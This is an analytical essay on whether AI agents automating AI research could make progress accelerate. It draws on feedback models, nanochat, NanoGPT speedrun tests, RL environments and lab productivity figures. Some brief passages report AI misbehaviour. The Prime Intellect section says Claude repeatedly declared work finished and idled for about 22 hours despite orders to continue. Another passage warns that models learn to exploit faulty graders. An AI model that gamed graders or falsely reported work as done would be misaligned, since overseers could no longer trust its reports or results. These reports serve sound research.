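Their basic model follows algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much training compute to reach the same capability. Acceleration sustains itself if:

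a + b × c > 1

- a is the effect of existing efficiency on the rate of further improvement.
- b is the effect of AI capability on the rate of improvement.
- c is the effect of efficiency on AI capability.

Each is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. The product b × c measures the feedback through AI, where better algorithms produce more capable models and those models find better algorithms. Without this feedback, a would have to exceed 1. In industries from farming to semiconductors, a has been well below 1 because each improvement makes the next one harder to find.

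Suppose a is 0.4, b is 0.5 and c is 0.8. The total is 0.8, so each doubling of efficiency lowers its growth rate by about 13%. AI is helping, but progress still slows unless developers add people or GPUs. If b rises to 0.9, the total is 1.12, and each doubling raises the growth rate by about 9%. The total can exceed 1 without full automation, but full automation doesn't guarantee that it will, because ideas might get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

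Cunningham and colleagues use existing data to estimate when acceleration would sustain itself. They assume that a given percentage increase in research effort eventually produces the same percentage increase in algorithmic efficiency, because both have roughly tripled every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Historically, the index has risen by about 6.5 points each time computing has grown by a factor of about 2.7 (one unit on a natural log scale). On these figures, acceleration sustains itself if each additional ECI point raises research productivity by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

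One test of whether models reach this threshold compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. It assumes that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start and a fourfold gain by the end, a figure that Anthropic's own staff reported for another model, Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have taken a gain of around tenfold.

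They think the fourfold figure is too high. A twofold gain, the upper end of the range in METR's survey of technical workers, would be only about 4% per point. So the best available estimate is that current feedback is too weak to sustain acceleration.

That finding depends heavily on the assumption that efficiency and effort grow at the same rate. Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates of efficiency growth, and using them instead changes the threshold a lot.

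| Growth in efficiency per year | Growth in research effort per year | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 3 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 3 times | 7% |
| 3 times | 5 times (assumed) | 23% |

If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as one estimate suggests, the 9% figure is already above the threshold. If research effort is growing faster than people assume, the threshold will take longer to reach. Research effort could well be growing that fast, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

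The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the gains probably came late in that period. If the first eight points made researchers 1.3 times as productive and the next eight multiplied their productivity by a further 3.1, the recent points were worth 14–15% each, close to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the feedback appears to be strengthening. In a note for METR, two of them call the calibration a loose first draft and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

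Acceleration could also start and then fade. If AI speeds up only some of the algorithms that training depends on, the others soon take up most of the computing time, and further gains shrink, as Amdahl's law predicts. Some improvements also have a ceiling, since code that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can get at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such temporary spurts because AI will almost certainly be better at some parts of model training than at others.

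Revenue might keep progress going after such a spurt, because more capable models earn more money to spend on GPUs and data. This loop is slower because it requires building chips and data centres, and local opposition in the United States led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

In a METR survey from August 2025, before most of this evidence existed, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective compute, which combines computing and algorithmic efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of past predictions, gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. The two forecasts don't directly conflict, because such a system might exist without progress accelerating much.

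### Whether small-scale gains carry over

Nearly all the public evidence comes from small models, because experiments on them take little compute. Karpathy's experiment directly tests whether improvements still work on a larger model.

Karpathy's agent worked on nanochat, a compact program for training language models, and tried its changes on a model with 12 layers, about the size of the original GPT from 2018. Karpathy then applied them to a model with 24 layers, roughly as capable as GPT-2, and they sped up training there too. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, the time eight H100s needed to reach GPT-2's score fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, or 11%. He repeated the run five times, and the average score was comfortably above GPT-2's.

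One setting on the same leaderboard did not carry over to a larger model. The amount of text the model processed before each update had been tuned at 12 layers and was too small for 26. Doubling it, with slightly shorter training, cut the time by 5%. Karpathy then wrote a rule that adjusts the setting to the size of the model. An agent that tunes only a small model could easily miss this problem, although it could also learn to test for it.

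The largest recent gain on nanochat came from a human contributor rather than the agent. The contributor found that a different public dataset worked better, and switching to it cut the training time by 27%, from 2.76 to 2.02 hours. Karpathy had tried several other datasets without success. This is one case, but it fits the pattern in which agents do well at tuning an existing setup and people still find some of the bigger changes.

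GPT-2 is far smaller than any frontier model. Karpathy's agent worked with 630 lines of code, and one training run costs less than $50. He thinks that doing the same for frontier models is "just engineering", with many agents tuning small models and moving the best ideas up to larger ones. The method should work, but many changes that help small models may not help larger ones. If half of the changes still helped after each of three increases in size, two or three of the agent's 20 would reach the largest model. A developer may also have to spend millions of dollars on computing to tell whether a change to pretraining has helped a model of that size.

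Some improvements help mainly at large scale, so a search on small models will miss them. Cunningham and colleagues cite research in which pretraining algorithms improved by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 a year at the frontier. They give an extreme version of this dependence on scale, in which capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms bring no benefit until T grows. Progress would then stall if compute stopped growing, however good the agents were.

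One encouraging case is Muon, a method for updating a model's weights. It was first developed for the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small GPT model as fast as possible, and developers now use it widely.

In a related task, Anthropic asks each new Claude model to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible without failing its correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

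The 52-fold speedup is remarkable, but it was possible only because the starting code was slow. Developers have already worked hard to optimise the code that trains frontier models, so it has much less room for improvement. The speedup also measures how fast the code runs, not how fast researchers work. Even if this kind of optimisation took up 20% of research time and could be done 52 times faster, research as a whole would be only 1.24 times as fast. The benefit of speeding up any single part of the process is limited by the share of time that part takes.

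Results are much weaker on code that experts have already improved. In a July research note, *Expenditure horizon*, METR (2026) started agents from the 78th record in the NanoGPT speedrun, when training already took only 86 seconds. METR estimated the budget up to which an agent achieves more than people would by spending the same amount. This limit was between zero and $3,000, depending on the model. Interviews with two frequent contributors suggested that people need about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each further 1% of speed. At that rate, $3,000 of human work would give a speed-up of about 1.2%, so agents were better value than people for at most the next percent or so.

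Much of the apparent progress was also luck. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to improve the record, but their final versions were no faster than the starting code when METR retested them. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did make real improvements. Experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost of most runs, partly because the agents had constant access to 32 GPUs and used them wastefully. METR tested agents working alone, but a person and an agent working together might do considerably better than either alone.

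By April 2026, agents had contributed four of the contest's recent records, according to another METR (2026) note. Developers may have trained later models on the contest's public history, which would make those models perform better on it than on unfamiliar problems.

In Anthropic's safety research, Claude agents developed a method that worked well in experiments but did not transfer cleanly to the models Anthropic uses in production. The research tested how well a strong model can learn from a weaker one's supervision. Two researchers spent a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing. People chose the problem and the scoring, but the agents designed every experiment.

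PostTrainBench is also limited as evidence about frontier models because much of the agents' success there comes from distillation, and a developer building the world's most capable model has no stronger model to copy. Such a developer has to rely on human experts, selection among the model's own attempts, or reinforcement learning, which agents on PostTrainBench seldom use. The agents also tend to stick with failing strategies, which would waste more compute at frontier scale, where a single failed run can use up months of computing.

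### Agents that build training environments

Agents could also speed up AI development by building the environments in which models practise during reinforcement learning. If they did this well, a better model could build better environments, and its successor could learn more from them. This process doesn't require a stronger model as long as a program can check the results.

In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt doubted that this would soon make progress faster than its existing trend. He argued that better environments are already part of that trend, since AI companies have been improving them for some time and progress would have been slower if they hadn't. Each improvement looks like a breakthrough to the people working on it, but a steady trend needs a regular supply of such improvements.

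He also sees no reason to expect a sudden jump when agents can build environments alone, because they will help people build environments before then, so the benefit should arrive gradually. He accepts that the loop could eventually accelerate progress in the same way as other automated AI research.

By his estimates, $1 billion would buy a million environments at $1,000 each, and the computing for training on one hard software task would cost $10 to $1,000. If an environment costs $1,000 to build and $1,000 to train on, free environments would halve the total cost. If it costs $100 to build and $1,000 to train on, they would save only 9%. Cheaper environments therefore help most when people would otherwise have to build each one carefully.

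Greenblatt guessed that a new type of high-quality environment takes engineers a few days to build. An agent might need to succeed at 24-hour tasks at least 80% of the time to build one mostly alone, which he expected about three years later, around 2028. Agents have since improved faster. Anthropic reports that the length of task they can complete now doubles about every four months, down from every seven. Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks, and METR measured at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

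METR's main measure requires success only half the time, so these figures don't mean that agents have nearly reached his threshold. Suppose agents could do three-hour tasks with 80% reliability in the spring of 2026. Reaching 24 hours would require three doublings, which would take one year at the faster rate and 21 months at the slower one. His date would then move from 2028 to 2027. Greenblatt acknowledges that the 24-hour guess is uncertain.

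In the studies of agent-built environments described earlier, agents copied existing simulations reliably, but many of the new tasks that language models invented were impossible to complete. Building environments is already partly automated, and checking them is the harder part. An unnoticed fault in a grader would do more damage in training than on a benchmark, because the next model would learn to exploit it.

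It is hard to tell whether this has already contributed to faster progress. Better environments could explain the shorter doubling time, but so could more computing power, better algorithms and more spending on data from human experts. No published analysis seems to separate their effects.

The loop also favours skills that a program can check, such as programming and mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, progress is more likely to accelerate in these narrow skills than across the whole economy. Algorithms could then improve rapidly while models improved only slowly at judging an unusual laboratory slide or deciding which customer complaint matters. Some narrow progress might spread to other work. For instance, if agents that optimise training found a way for models to learn from very few examples, laboratory work and accounting would benefit too.

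### What the laboratories measure

AI companies have the most direct evidence on how much agents speed up research. Their published figures show rapid change, but most don't measure research speed.

| Measure | Reported figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's merged code that Claude wrote, May 2026 | More than 80% | Counts amount of code, not its importance |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, 2026 against 2024 | 8 times | Anthropic itself says this overstates productivity |
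| Output with Claude Mythos Preview, by researchers' own estimate, March 2026 | 4 times | People judged their own work |
| Claude's success on open-ended coding tasks, May 2026 | 76%, up 50 points in six months | Another Claude model judged success |
| Cases where Mythos Preview chose a better next research step than a person | 64% | Anthropic picked moments when the person had gone wrong |
| Daily AI spending of the median OpenAI researcher, February to August 2026 | From almost nothing to about $600 | Measures use, not results |

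The last figure comes from a chart in an OpenAI report that Willison (2026) reproduces. Spending rose most steeply after July, and he guesses that researchers had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. A company wouldn't keep paying $600 a day for each researcher if it saw no benefit, so the spending suggests that the tools are useful. It doesn't show how useful they are, and AI companies have reasons to use their own products heavily.

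Amdahl's law can be used to check the claim of fourfold output. If agents are ten times faster than researchers at the work they take over, that work must have used to take up about 83% of researchers' time for total output to quadruple. Even if agents did the work instantly, the share would have to be 75%. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would require a share of only 32% to 56% at the same tenfold speed. These lower shares seem easier to believe for most jobs, although researchers at an AI company may well be ahead of other technical workers.

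Self-reports have also been wrong before. Cunningham and colleagues point to a 2025 METR study that measured AI's effect on engineers and found that it made them less productive. Both the models and people's experience with them have improved since, so that result is weak evidence about current tools, but it shows why a poll can't replace an experiment. Anthropic acknowledges that the true gain in March 2026 was probably somewhat below the 4 times its staff reported.

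The test of research judgement comes closest to measuring the skill that agents most clearly lack. Anthropic took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had followed an unhelpful direction, showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which had seen how the session ended, judged the answers. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher in 51% of cases, and Mythos Preview did so in 64%. With 129 cases, each figure has a margin of error of about eight or nine percentage points.

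The person had chosen badly in every case, so a score above 50% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. It might do worse than them in situations where they chose well. The rise in scores between models is more informative, because each model was tested on the same cases.

Anthropic argues that agents don't need great judgement to make a large difference. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, most progress comes from making something larger, finding what breaks and fixing it, which agents now do well. If people spent most of their time choosing directions and agents did the rest, each researcher could steer much more work.

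An independent experiment supports part of this argument. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 spent about two weeks on a version of the NanoGPT contest. The agents had to reach a given quality in as few training steps as possible, and could change only the method for updating the weights and that method's settings. In about 10,000 training runs and 14,000 GPU-hours, they got down to 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990.

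The agents' lead was 2%, and they relied on people to get it. They combined and tuned methods that human contributors had published, some during the experiment. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. People also intervened about 100 times, though mostly to check on progress.

A junior researcher would soon learn to avoid some of the agents' failures. The agents added components without testing whether the older ones still helped, and removing some components made the best version faster. They sometimes rejected a new method before tuning its basic settings. Claude repeatedly declared the work finished and waited for instructions, despite clear orders to continue. In the first run, it was idle for about 22 hours. Prime Intellect calls the setup improvised and regards the result as a lower bound on what agents can do.

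If agents need a steady supply of human ideas, faster experiments will help only until the agents run out of ideas to test. More capable agents might come up with their own, and GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are no longer the best models. Better data from the companies would make this easier to judge. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how much they spend on researchers, experiments and running AI for research, and what share of their technical advances came from AI. They also suggest a cheap survey in which managers estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would add little, a lack of GPUs would soon limit progress even with an unlimited number of automated researchers.
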